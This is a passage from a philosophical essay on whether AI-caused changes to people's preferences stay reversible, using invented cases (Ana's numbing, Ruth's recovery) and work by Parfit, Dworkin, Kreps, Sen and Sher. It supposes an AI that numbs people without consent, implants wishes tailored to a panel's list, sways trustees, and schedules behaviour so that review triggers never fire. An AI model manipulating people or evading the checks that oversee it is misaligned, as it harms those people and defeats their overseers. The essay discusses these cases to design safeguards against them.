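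Elster contrasted the fox with people who deliberately shape their wishes to fit their situation, which he called character planning and did not object to. The difference is surprisingly hard to state. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, points out that it can't just be whether the process is conscious, because people also come to want food and sleep without deciding to. It also isn't enough for a preference to be supported by a higher-order preference, a preference about what to prefer. He borrows Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman whose upbringing has taught her to want to be obedient to her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she had no such disobedient wants. Her reluctance may well be more truly her own than her wish to be rid of it.

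Higher-order preferences don't help with the numbing either, because it removed Ana's wish to care along with the caring. Colburn thinks the problem with adaptive preferences is covert influence, meaning that the person must be unaware of what really explains the preference. This fits the fox, who could hardly go on thinking the grapes were sour if he knew why he thought so. It doesn't fit Ana as well, because an AI could fully explain the electric current to her and she would still be numb. Colburn could reply that she never decided for herself to be indifferent, but if the AI cured her without asking, she wouldn't have decided on the cure either.

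Bovens proposed in *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992) that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences, while sour grapes does not. The complete numbing would pass this test easily, because it leaves Ana with no wish that conflicts with her indifference.

### A wish that would arise if something went wrong

Instead of asking for anyone's verdict on the change, a rule could ask whether the person would still object if it had gone badly. That depends on her responsiveness, which we can measure without settling whether she needs it to be able to go back:

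Responsiveness = Pr(wish to reverse | the change is bad) − Pr(wish to reverse | the change is good)

The subtraction is necessary because a wish that arises whatever happens is useless as a warning. Doctors can judge a diagnostic test the same way, by subtracting the share of healthy people who test positive from the share of ill people who do. Here are some invented values for a ten-year period.

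| Change | Wish if bad | Wish if good | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cure | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| The numbing | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| The numbing with an implanted craving | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| The cure with ringing in the ears | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Ruth's recovery | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

A rule requiring a score of at least 0.5 would permit the cure and Ruth's recovery and forbid the other three. An AI could no longer comply by making people miserable or giving them a pointless wish, because both raise the second number as well as the first.

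Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* comes close to this idea, but only in one of its five constraints. Another constraint, inner coherence, limits how much a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values conflict over time. The numbing would do well on this constraint, because once Ana no longer cares about her daughter, she isn't torn between working late and reading to her. A third constraint, epistemic integrity, requires that the AI not make her factual beliefs less accurate. The numbing need not violate it, because the numb Ana can still know every relevant fact.

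Kanwal and Tran's constraint on empowerment is more useful. When the AI is unsure what someone really wants, it must avoid steering her onto a path that narrows her "evaluative or epistemic flexibility". Evaluative flexibility presumably includes being able to reach a new judgement about what matters, which the numb Ana can't do about her daughter. Kanwal and Tran don't say how to measure it, but the responsiveness score could be one way. But the duty weakens as the AI becomes more certain, so an AI confident that Ana valued only her mood would have little reason to keep her flexible.

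They also suggest improving their limit on how far an AI may shift someone's preferences by comparing the AI's effect with something other than doing nothing. An AI that teaches could be compared with what a human tutor would have done. For Ana and Ruth, the comparison could be with a good doctor, who would try to cure both of them and would not numb anybody. The limit would then permit the two recoveries and forbid the numbing. But a good doctor is someone with sound views about which changes are good for patients, so choosing the doctor would require the same difficult judgement.

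### What counts as bad

The responsiveness test needs its own standard for what counts as bad, since it depends on what would happen if the change were bad. The ill Ruth thinks gaining weight is about the worst thing a treatment could do. If we use her definition of "bad", her recovery counts as a bad outcome. The recovered Ruth has hardly any wish to reverse it, so the score falls to about 0.

A panel could list outcomes that nearly everyone would count as bad, such as constant pain, loss of memory or the collapse of a friendship. This should be much easier to agree on than which lives are best. But a short list might permit the numbing, since even the numb Ana would press the switch if the device hurt her. The list must therefore include the particular things each person cared about beforehand. Someone would then have to cross thinness off Ruth's list. Deciding which of her values to discount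 seems a smaller judgement than choosing her whole future, but it is still the kind that Carroll and colleagues think designers must make if they don't want their AI to do almost nothing.

### Running the test

It would be unethical to make Ana's treatment go wrong on purpose to find out whether she would object, so researchers would have to learn from cases that went wrong by accident. If the cure goes badly for one patient in a hundred, a trial with 2,000 patients would include about 20 such cases. About 16 of the 20 would want to go back if the change had a score like the cure's, and probably none would if it were like the numbing. That difference is large enough to detect. If hardly anyone in the bad cases wants to go back, the change fails regardless of the rate in the good cases, because the difference between the two rates can't be larger than the rate in the bad cases.

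The researchers couldn't find the 20 bad cases by waiting for complaints, because the test is meant to show whether people complain when they should. They would need other evidence, such as brain scans, work records or interviews with families. Watching what the patients choose wouldn't be enough either. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a paper on how recommender systems affect their users, argues that behaviour is a poor guide to what people want to want. It cites Amartya Sen's view that learning someone's preferences also takes introspection and discussion. A user may watch a video only because it caught his eye. Similarly, Ana may leave the switch alone for reasons other than approving of the change.

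Discussion has its own risks. The numb Ana might say she would want to go back only because she knows a mother is supposed to say so. And if the AI knew which outcomes were on the panel's list, it could implant a wish to go back for each of them and no others. Ana would then object to losing her memory of her daughter's childhood, which was on the list, but remain indifferent if her daughter stopped speaking to her, which was not. The panel would have to keep part of its list secret and change it from time to time.

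Small changes need particular care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that love can transform someone although no single step does. In its example, coffee or dinner with a new acquaintance changes nobody, but after some decades the person has different projects and sees the world differently. An AI could remove someone's responsiveness just as gradually. If each of a hundred adjustments left her with 99 percent of what she had before it, each would look harmless, but she would end up with about 37 percent of what she started with (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The test should therefore compare her with how she was before the first adjustment.

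### Good changes that close off alternatives

Some of the best things that happen to people make them less able to regret what they have given up. Suppose a man feels little for his newborn daughter, and an AI helps him to love her. The change may go badly in some respects, such as leading him to turn down a job abroad he had wanted for years and lose most of his friends, but he is still unlikely to wish he loved her less. If the chance of that wish is 0.05 when things go badly and 0.01 when they go well, his score is 0.04, hardly better than the score for the numbing. A rule based on responsiveness would therefore stop the AI from helping him.

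One might count all the reasons he can respond to, not only reasons to undo this one change. He still minds losing his friends, and he now also minds when his daughter is ill or unhappy, so he may respond to more reasons than before. The numb Ana responds to fewer. But adding up reasons requires deciding how much each is worth. When a heavy drinker loses all interest in alcohol, he stops responding to the attractions of a good whisky and perhaps of an evening with old friends in a pub, and he may start responding to his children again. Few people would hesitate over which matters more, but they can't get that answer from the formula.

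Another possibility is to exempt changes the person has knowingly agreed to. The new father could then ask for help in loving his daughter, in the same spirit as people who marry or join a religious order. Paul would say the father can't fully know what he is agreeing to, but the same is true of anyone who decides to have a child. Ruth's treatment would pass the test without this exemption, although treating her without consent would raise separate questions. Ana never agreed to the numbing and would have refused it if asked on an ordinary day. But on her worst days she might have asked for it, because some people in despair want above all to stop feeling anything. The exemption would then let the AI do as she asked.

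## Could someone else hold the wish to go back?

The wish to reverse a change doesn't have to belong to the person who was changed. She returns to her baseline if anyone notices what she has lost, minds the loss, and acts to reverse it. In the numbing, the main obstacle is that Ana doesn't mind her loss, but her sister might mind it a great deal. Ana herself might also have minded the prospect a week before the AI altered her, and she could have left instructions to undo the change.

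Strictly speaking, this doesn't raise Ana's practical score, which counts only what she would be moved to do after the change. It gives her another way of getting back. If she has a 1 percent chance of going back within ten years, and someone else has an independent 50 percent chance of bringing her back, the chance that she returns is

1 − (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.505

and nearly all of that comes from the other person.

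### The nobleman's promise

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a legal document that will give the land away unless his wife agrees to revoke it. He also makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only "his corrupted later self".

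Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016) recounts that the husband's ideals do fade. When he inherits the land, he asks his wife to revoke the document and says he releases her from her promise. Normally, the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. But the wife believes that the man she made her promise to no longer exists, so the man now asking cannot release her.

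The nobleman needs his wife because he can't bind himself. Thomas Hobbes argued that someone who is bound only to himself is not bound, because he can release himself. If Ana left a note in her drawer reminding herself to press the switch, it would have the same weakness, since the numb Ana could throw it away. If her sister has a second switch and has promised to use it, Ana's later opinion no longer decides whether she goes back.

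Whether the young nobleman has gone depends on what links a person to her earlier self. Parfit (1973) distinguishes psychological connectedness from continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, acting on an earlier intention or showing the same lasting trait. Continuity is a chain of such links and, as he defines it, has no degrees. The numb Ana is continuous with the old one and remembers everything, but she has lost many of the old Ana's intentions and traits that the cured Ana has kept. Her sister therefore has some reason to take "I release you" less seriously from the numb Ana than from the cured one. But Ruth's recovery from anorexia would break many links too. While she was ill, she could have asked a friend to make the same promise and called her recovered self corrupted.

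### Ulysses contracts

Some psychiatric patients make arrangements like the nobleman's. A Ulysses contract, or self-binding directive, is an advance instruction to override one's own later refusal. It is named after Homer's hero, who had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that patients can use a directive to consent in advance to compulsory admission and treatment in a crisis, and that they cannot revoke it in the circumstances for which they wrote it. Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008, according to van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*. German law has no explicit provision for them.

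In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) found that 82 percent of 565 people with the condition endorsed the directives and 12 percent rejected them. Of the supporters, 89 percent said that illness distorts their thinking, while 40 percent of the opponents said that their thinking when unwell was valid. The true level of support may be lower, because fewer than 6 percent of the people on a charity's mailing list completed the survey, and the question began by mentioning that some people think such a statement is a good idea.

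Bipolar episodes usually end, so a patient can say afterwards whether the doctors were right to overrule her. When she writes a directive, she also often knows from experience what she is guarding against. The numbing would not end by itself, and Ana would have to write her directive without ever having been numb.

It also matters whether the later self can make decisions. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* (Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth, 2020) concludes that compulsory care of this kind is not justified when there is significant uncertainty about its benefit or about the patient's competence to decide. The numb Ana would probably pass a competence test. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) explains that in England and Wales a patient must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate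 a decision. An earlier decision cannot bind a patient who can do all this. A lawyer might argue that Ana can't properly weigh information about her daughter, but one could say the same of anybody who had stopped caring about a relative.

Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, thinks that advance instructions could help when a patient can no longer decide, for example because of untreatable mania. If only her personality has changed, he thinks removing her brain implant would be far too intrusive, even if she asked for this beforehand. But Richter is discussing a patient who chose the implant. Ana never agreed to the current, and turning it off requires no surgery, so the case for following her instructions is stronger.

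### Margo

A well-known dispute about dementia also concerns how much an earlier self may demand. Andrew Firlik, then a medical student, wrote about a woman named Margo who had Alzheimer's disease. She painted much the same picture every day, read mysteries without keeping her place, and seemed to him one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked what doctors should do if Margo had, years earlier, signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness once she had dementia.

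Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying music, from critical interests, which concern what makes one's life good as a whole. Margo can no longer form a view about her critical interests, but he thought that she still has them and that her earlier view is the best guide to them. He concluded that the doctors should follow the document even though she is enjoying herself.

Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied in 1995 that healthy people know little about what dementia will be like for them, and that many have no such plan for the shape of their lives. The woman now has interests in her painting and her music. Dresser thought doctors should not sacrifice these interests to preferences the woman no longer has.

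Dworkin's argument seems to favour reversing the numbing, because Ana's love for her daughter and her work are central to her critical interests. But it depends on Margo having lost the ability to judge her life as a whole. Dworkin accepted that people who still have that ability may change their minds, and the numb Ana may still have it. Dresser's argument seems to favour leaving her numb, but it is also weaker here, because following Margo's instructions might let her die, whereas following Ana's would return her to a life she used to value. Both arguments favour keeping the cure, because Ana wanted it beforehand and is content with it now.

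*Euthanasia in Dementia* describes a Dutch case from 2004 that raised a similar problem before the wish had gone. A 65-year-old man with early Alzheimer's disease repeatedly asked his doctor for help to die. A consulting doctor could not confirm that the man's suffering was unbearable, and noted that it would diminish as the illness progressed and he became less aware of his deficits. That prospect may comfort someone with an incurable illness, but it would be no reason to allow the numbing, since any horror Ana felt about it would fade as soon as the current came on.

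### Asking with the current off

With a reversible brain device, doctors can sometimes bring back the earlier person and ask what he thinks, which the nobleman's wife can't do with her young husband. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease whose brain stimulation made him manic three years after surgery. He behaved chaotically, ran up serious debts and lost the capacity to make decisions, and a mood stabilizer didn't help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his judgement returned but his movement symptoms left him bedridden, and no setting in between avoided both problems.

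The patient could live in a nursing home with a clear mind, or on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move about reasonably well. His doctors considered him competent when they were not stimulating him, and in that condition he chose the ward. They had him legally committed there, as he wished.

The case shows that an earlier self can sometimes take part in the decision as a living person, if someone has full control over when the earlier state returns. It also shows that this self may prefer the change, so giving the unaltered person authority wouldn't always mean reversing it.

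One case can't settle which state should have authority. Richter notes that the philosophers Walter Glannon and Felicitas Kraemer have read it differently. Glannon discusses it as a problem of autonomy, because the man made an autonomous decision that would take away his capacity to make later ones. Kraemer suggests he may have felt authentic when stimulated and alienated when not. Richter objects that this is speculation without the man's own testimony, and that he is only one patient.

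*Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* (Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, 2018) argues that case reports can be a starting point for ethical analysis but are weak evidence. It also agrees with critics that personality changes after stimulation seem relatively rare. More cases would show how often such conflicts occur, but not which choice should prevail. If 90 out of 100 such patients chose stimulation while it was off, we would know what unstimulated patients tend to want, but not why their choice should bind them afterwards. The Dutch doctors could largely avoid that question because their patient was competent in only one state, whereas the numb Ana is probably competent in both.

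Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, suggest asking whether patients experience a change in their identity as disruptive or liberating. This question is sensible for most patients, but Ana, while numb, would report no disruption.

Meier and D'Sa propose that doctors ask such patients about treatment twice, once with the device on and once with it off. They imagine a woman with bowel cancer whose stimulator relieves her Parkinson's disease but lowers her mood. With it on, she prefers a simple operation that leaves the cancer in place. With it off, she feels able to face a harder operation that might remove it. She is competent both times. The doctors need to find her more authentic preference only because her two answers differ, and Meier and D'Sa discuss five ways to do this.

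In the numbing case, Ana would presumably reject the change with the current off and accept it with the current on. The five apply to this case as follows.

| Strategy | What happens to Ana | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the state she is usually in | She stays numb once the current has been on long enough | An AI can make any state the usual one by waiting |
| Follow her latest decision | It depends on which state comes last | Whoever schedules the questions can choose the answer |
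| Follow her earliest decision | She goes back | She has had the least time to gather information |
| Show her the reasons she gave in the other state | She probably still disagrees with herself | She has no neutral state from which to compare them |
| Redesign the options until both answers agree | She gets the cure, if the AI stops offering the numbing | Someone must decide which options to remove |

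The last row follows from the ratings invented earlier, in which Ana prefers the cured life to the untreated one both when she is untreated and when she is numb. As long as she wants the cure in both states, no strategy is needed for the cure itself.

Meier and D'Sa don't recommend one strategy over the others. They point out that a stimulator can become part of someone's identity, so her authentic preference may be the one she expresses while it is on. They also warn that the check is less suitable for psychiatric patients, because turning the device off may cause extreme distress or put them in danger. A competent patient may also refuse the check, as the numb Ana probably would, so if Ana is to have such checks, someone must arrange them before the change.

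One way is to make the change lapse. Pugh and colleagues observe that people who take pills must keep deciding to continue, often when the effect has weakened. Brain stimulation continues by default, and the patient decides whether to stop it while under its influence. A designer could make Ana's current more like a pill by having it stop once a year and restart only if she asks for it at her baseline. If she had a 95 percent chance of refusing the numbing in that state, she probably wouldn't restart it after the first stop.

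The cured Ana would pay for this protection. She would be depressed at each stop, and depression might convince her that treatment was pointless. If the chance of her refusing was 5 percent each time, the chance that she would lose the cure at one of ten yearly stops would be

1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Stopping only once in the first year would limit the risk to 5 percent. Her doctors could also ask her again over several days before accepting a refusal, but she would be depressed during that time.

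### A sister with a second switch

An unaltered person could watch over Ana instead. Suppose her sister has a second switch. Over ten years, she might have a 95 percent chance of noticing that Ana no longer cares about her daughter, a 95 percent chance of minding, and a 60 percent chance of acting. That gives her about a 54 percent chance of bringing Ana back. After the cure, she would see Ana reading to her daughter again, and might have a 1 percent chance of pressing the switch. Unlike reminders and easier switches, a trustee like this can supply the concern that the numbing removed.

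The numb Ana would object that this is coercion. She is content, she understands what happened, and she doesn't want her mood to fall from 8 to 3. Her sister might answer that the AI acted first and without permission, so reversing the change only undoes a wrong. That is a good answer after a week, but after ten years Ana may have a new job and a partner who has never known her any other way, and taking that life from her would also be a serious harm.

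The objection is weaker if the sister may turn the current off only for an afternoon, after which the restored Ana decides whether it comes back on. This is still coercion, and the numb Ana may never get her way again, but Ana makes the lasting decision. The limit also partly protects the cured Ana from a husband who preferred her when she depended on him. He could make her miserable for an afternoon, but he couldn't keep her depressed if she asked for the current back.

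Trustees also change over time. The sister may come to find the new Ana easier company, or she may move abroad or die. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that she stops acting as a trustee, there is about a 35 percent chance that she will still be one after ten years. Other trustees may defer to Ana, who tells them every week that she is happy, or to an AI that seems to know her better than they do. Meier and D'Sa doubt that clinicians usually know a patient's life well enough to notice subtle changes. A relative may, but involving one can bring other influences into the decision.

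Fixed terms and replacements would help with drift, and a panel would depend less on any one person. Suppose there are three trustees, each with a 60 percent chance of acting against the numbing and a 5 percent chance of wrongly acting against the cure. If any one of them can act alone, the panel has about a 94 percent chance of acting against the numbing and a 14 percent chance of wrongly acting against the cure. If two must agree, those chances fall to 65 percent and less than 1 percent. Letting one act alone seems better if she can order only an afternoon's test, since a false alarm then does limited harm. But these figures hold only if the trustees judge independently. If all three rely on the AI's reports about Ana, they may all make the same mistake.

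The AI might also alter the trustees. If it earns points for every year that Ana stays as she is, it has a reason to reassure her sister, and even short conversations with a chatbot have shifted people's moral judgements for two weeks. The rule could forbid the AI to communicate with trustees and have them judge the same sample cases at the start and each year. If a sister who once called the numbing terrible now calls it harmless, someone should find out why. Appointing more people to watch the trustees solves the problem only if the AI cannot influence the last people in the chain.

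### Triggers agreed beforehand

An AI wouldn't grow fond of the numb Ana or get tired of checking on her. Before any change, Ana could agree to conditions under which the AI would turn off the current, such as her going sixty days without asking how her daughter is.

Richter discusses a similar case in medicine, implants that could predict epileptic seizures and respond without asking the patient each time, relying on consent she gave at the start. He thinks she should be able to override the device when she has enough information to decide well. That seems right for epilepsy, but if the numb Ana could override her triggers, she would, and they would no longer protect her. As with the sister, a trigger would be less intrusive if it started an afternoon's test and left the lasting decision to the restored Ana.

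Triggers can also respond wrongly to a situation. Richter discusses the example of a woman whose implant automatically treats her depression, and asks how the implant could detect that she is at a funeral, where sadness is appropriate. Similarly, if the cured Ana's daughter spent the summer with her grandparents, sixty days might pass without a bedtime story, and a trigger based on bedtime stories would bring Ana's depression back for an afternoon. The numb Ana might read to her daughter every night out of habit and never set off the trigger.

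The AI could keep the trigger from going off by putting the bedtime story in Ana's calendar so that she reads it. If the AI gains when the triggers never go off, it should not be in charge of them. A separate device with no stake in the result could watch for them instead. The list would also need revising, because a trigger about bedtime stories makes little sense once Ana's daughter is sixteen. Ana might delete the whole list while she is numb, so she should be able to change it only when she is at her baseline.

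### When nobody is left unaltered

Suppose the AI numbs everyone. Ana's sister and the panel members no longer mind what has happened to her. They can still read the instructions Ana left, but they see no reason to carry them out. People would object if somebody turned off their current, and nobody wants to order the test. Automatic triggers might still work if no one has removed them.

A gradual change could be even harder to catch. If everyone's affection for their children faded slightly each year, Ana would be like other parents, and her sister would never notice anything unusual about her.

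To prevent this, a design would have to set aside some people whom the AI does not alter or influence. They would need reliable records of what everyone was like before, and the power to order tests. They would also need successors, and it might be hard to find people whose values hadn't already been changed by growing up with altered parents.

A rotation would avoid creating a permanent class of guardians. If everyone spent one week a year with the current off, about 2 percent of people would be at their baseline at any time, and they could have the power to order tests that week. They would have the advantage of knowing both states. But if long stimulation had changed their brains, a week off might not restore them, so the design would still need some people who had never had the change.

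These precautions would be easy to take with the cure. Only people with severe depression would receive it, so many people would remain unaltered without anyone going untreated. The precautions are harder to take with a good change meant for everyone. If an AI made people less cruel, the people set aside would be as cruel as before, and they would have the power to interrupt everyone else's improvement. Changing everyone would avoid that, but if the change turned out to have numbed people, nobody would be left who wanted to undo it.

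## Is an undo option that nobody will ever want worth anything?

If an AI numbed everyone, their off switches could still work perfectly, and somebody would have to spend money to keep them working. Whether that money would be wasted depends on what makes an option valuable. The simplest answer is that an option is valuable because people may use it.

### Options valued by their use

In standard economic theory, a set of options is worth as much as the best option in it, because that is the one the person will choose. Economists call this value the set's indirect utility. Amartya Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, explains that under this theory a shopper would be just as well off if everything she could afford vanished from the shops except the goods she was going to buy anyway. The theory also implies that Ana would be no worse off if somebody took away her switch, because after either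 the cure or the numbing she would rather stay as she is.

But people often don't know what they will want. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, models people who choose a set of options now and pick one option from it later. They consider a set at least as good as any part of it, and they may prefer two sets combined to either one alone. A woman booking a restaurant for next month might prefer one that serves both fish and steak, because she can't tell which she will feel like. As the economist Sadowski writes it, the value of a set A in this model is

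V(A) = Σ over s of π(s) × (max over x in A of u_s(x))

Here s is one of the tastes she might turn out to have, π(s) is its probability, and u_s(x) is how much she would value option x if she had that taste. We take the value of the best option for each possible taste and average these values, weighted by probability.

Suppose Ana will value staying as she is at 80 units whatever happens, but there is a 1 percent chance that she will come to value going back at 100. Her expected value is 80 without the switch and 0.99 × 80 + 0.01 × 100 = 80.2 with it, so the switch is worth 0.2 units. This equals the chance that she will prefer to return multiplied by what she would then gain (0.01 × 20). If maintaining the switch took away more than 0.2 units, it wouldn't be worth keeping. If there were no chance that she would prefer to return, the switch would be worth 0, however large the gain might have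 been.

On this view, an AI can destroy most of an undo option's value while leaving the option available. When the AI blunted the anxious man's interest in music, his chance of going back within ten years fell from about 48 percent to about 5 percent. If going back would have gained him 20 units, his undo option was worth about 9.6 units before and about 1 afterwards. But Ana's cure lowers the value of her option to return to depression in the same way, and nobody would count that against the cure.

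It may be rare for someone to have exactly 0 chance of wanting to undo a change. Kreps later reinterpreted his analysis of the preference for flexibility as a model of unforeseen events, and *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini) extends that analysis. Nehring (1999) also connects this preference with people's expectation that unforeseen things will happen. Nobody can list everything that might make the cured Ana want her switch in nine years' time, so it would be rash to put her chance of wanting it at 0.

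This argument is weaker in Ana's case if the numbing is complete, because no surprise could then make her want to go back for the sake of her daughter or her work. Her switch would still have some value because it protects her against other surprises, such as the device starting to burn her skin.

### Whose tastes enter the sum

Kreps's formula uses each possible taste both to predict what the person will choose and to measure how good that choice is for her. In the case of the numbing, we may want to use different tastes for the two purposes. Before any change, Ana rated a year of numbness 0 and an untreated year 3, so by her earlier tastes ten untreated years would be worth 30 units more than ten numb ones. But her tastes while numb determine whether she presses the switch.

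| Whose tastes value the return | Whose tastes decide whether to press | Value of the switch after the numbing | Value after the complete numbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later Ana's | Later Ana's | 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 | 0 |
| Earlier Ana's | Later Ana's | 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 | 0 |
| Earlier Ana's | Earlier Ana's | 30 | 30 |

The first row uses Kreps's own method. The second gives nearly the same answer, because the size of Ana's gain from pressing the switch matters little when she almost certainly won't press it. The third assumes that Ana will still love her daughter when she decides whether to press it, which is false after the numbing. It measures how much Ana would gain, by her earlier tastes, if someone else pressed the switch for her.

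An extra option can even do harm when a person chooses by one set of values and we judge the result by another. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that Ruth, having recovered from anorexia, will briefly return to her old outlook and undo her treatment. A year of illness is 4 units better than a year of recovery by the values she had when she was ill, so by those values the undo option is worth 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 units for each year that would follow. A year of illness is 7 units worse by the values she has now, which makes the option worth −0.35 units. Kreps's principle that a larger set of options is never worse fails here because the two sets of values differ.

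In *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom*, Sher (2015) describes a smoker who wants to bind his own hands so that he can't smoke. Anyone who sides with his wish to quit is making a value judgement, even if a good understanding of addiction supports it. Similarly, the formula doesn't determine whether we should use Ruth's present values or the ones she had when she was ill.

### Fasting and starving

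Sen thinks options can matter even if people don't use them. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but the person fasting could choose to eat. If her food disappeared, she would lose something even though she wasn't going to eat it, because she could no longer fast. Sen proposes including the alternatives in the description of what a person does. Choosing x from a large set S is then written x/S, and it differs from x/T, choosing x from a smaller set T.

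This fits the cured Ana quite well. If she has a switch, she is continuing a treatment she could stop, and she may care about that. Sen says he might choose *The Times* over other newspapers, but if the government insisted that everyone read only *The Times*, he might read another paper or none. The cured Ana might similarly come to resent a cure she was not allowed to give up.

The numb Ana is harder to compare with someone who is fasting, because a person who fasts usually wants to eat and decides not to, whereas the numb Ana isn't resisting any desire. She is more like a woman who has plenty of food but whose appetite somebody has destroyed, and it would be strange to say that this woman was fasting.

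Bhattacharya (2020), in *When and why might choice in public services have intrinsic (dis)value?*, separates the value of choosing from the value of what people get. He imagines two worlds. In one, families choose their children's schools. In the other, an all-knowing planner gives each family the school it would have chosen, so every child goes to the same school in both worlds. If the first world is better in any way, choice has value in itself. It might also be worse, because choosing takes effort and can lead to regret. We can similarly compare Ana with a switch she never presses to Ana with no switch, and researchers can test how people feel about options they leave unused. But feelings can't settle whether the switch has value for the numb Ana, since the AI could make her feel the same with or without it.

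Sher's example of an unused freedom is closer to her case. He describes a woman who would never criticise the government because she feels she should be loyal to it whatever it does. Her right to criticise is worth 0 to her by Kreps's formula, but few people would conclude that the government may take it away. If the government had made her loyal by drugging her, most people would probably think it even more important for her to keep the right.

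Sher distinguishes option value, which is what Kreps's formula measures, from access value, which is the value of having certain things within reach whether or not one takes them. His overall measure is a weighted average:

total value = α × option value + (1 − α) × access value

The access value is the sum of the values assigned to a list of attributes that matter, counting only those that at least one available option has. For Ana, the list could contain a good mood and love for her daughter. Sher also allows an attribute for having two good things at once. In his example, an option to oppose the government without punishment is worth more than two separate options, one to oppose it and one to avoid punishment. Suppose each attribute on Ana's list is worth 1 unit.

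| Ana's situation | Good mood | Love for her daughter | Both at once | Access value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numb, no switch | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Numb, with a switch | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Cured, no switch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Cured, with a switch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The switch adds 1 unit after the numbing and nothing after the cure. It adds that unit even if the numbing is complete, because access value doesn't depend on what Ana will want. But these figures depend on which attributes are listed. If love for her daughter were not listed, the switch would add nothing after the numbing either. Sher accepts that choosing the attributes requires a value judgement.

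### Unwanted because it is worse, or because the wish is gone

A simpler measure counts a person's options and ignores what they are. Bhattacharya lists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu (1990) among those who have treated freedom as depending on this number. By this counting rule, the switch raises Ana's total from one to two after either change, but so would a switch that gave her a permanent headache. Bhattacharya also mentions an example of two cans of beer that differ only in their bar codes. Under the counting rule, the second can makes the drinker freer, and an AI could exploit this by giving Ana dozens of nearly identical switches.

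Other writers count an option only if a reasonable person might prefer it. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden proposed such a rule in 1982, and Pattanaik and Xu a similar one in 1998. Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, describes one of Jones and Sugden's examples. A prison stops locking its cells at night, but guards will shoot any prisoner who comes out. Leaving the cell is a dominated option, meaning that any rational person must rank it below another option he already had, in this case staying in. On Jones and Sugden's view, being able to leave adds nothing of value to the prisoner's choice.

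People may leave an undo option unused for the same reason. On an ordinary day, any reasonable person in Ana's place would rather stay cured, so the option of returning to depression is dominated.

Undoing the numbing isn't a dominated option. Ana would lose five points of mood but get back her love for her daughter and her interest in her work, and a reasonable person could think that worthwhile, as her earlier self did. The numb Ana lacks the wish to go back only because the AI removed it. Under the reasonable-preference rule, her switch therefore has value and the cured Ana's has none, although neither woman wants to use hers.

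Under this rule, the value of an undo option depends on what a reasonable person might prefer, so an AI can't make the numb Ana's option worthless by changing her desires. This is a great advantage over Kreps's formula for anyone designing a reversibility constraint.

Once Ana is cured, switching back is a worse choice than staying cured unless something unusual happens. If pressing the switch were the only way to give her daughter a kidney, for example, a reasonable person might well press it. Nobody can rule out such events beforehand, so designers shouldn't treat the switch as worthless, even though it will be on most days.

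The rule also needs a definition of reasonable preferences. Costella (2023) points out in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* that no definition is generally accepted. One proposal is to derive a person's reasonable preferences from her own deeper values, but she may not know how each value ranks her options, and an outsider would find it even harder to tell.

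Costella argues that a person can express herself by turning an option down, provided that it differs from her favourite in a way that matters to her. An option differs in this way if she can compare it with her favourite, isn't indifferent between the two, and doesn't find it worse in every respect she cares about. Her example is Bob, who wants to be a doctor until the government closes the medical schools, and then comes to prefer farming. Medicine is still better in some respects he cares about, so by Costella's measure the closures have made him less free, even judged by his current preferences.

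Ana's way back would also pass this test if the AI had only made her give her daughter less weight. But the complete numbing removes her care for her daughter entirely. If all Ana has left is an interest in comfort and good spirits, going back is worse by every standard she still holds, and the switch does nothing for her self-expression. Costella says her own account doesn't solve the problem of changes to what people care about, and that in such cases an option may add to someone's freedom without adding to her self-expression. This is a serious gap for a reversibility constraint, because an AI could make Ana's way back count for less by altering her more thoroughly. The AI can't change the standard of what is reasonable by changing Ana, although people will disagree about what that standard is.

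### The value of saying no

Thomas Hurka thinks that even dominated options add value because, as Gustafsson reports, he considers it good in itself for people to have an effect on the world. Someone who chooses from ten options makes one thing happen and prevents nine others, and she is responsible for all of it. If she were simply given the best option, she would have nothing to reject. On this view, the cured Ana does something of value whenever she decides to leave the switch alone.

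Gustafsson replies with the example of an employee whose boss allows her to lower her salary to any amount. She can now refuse many pay cuts, but this hardly seems good for her. Hurka sets aside trivial choices that have nothing to do with a person's important goals, but the offer isn't trivial in that sense, because a large pay cut would affect her whole life.

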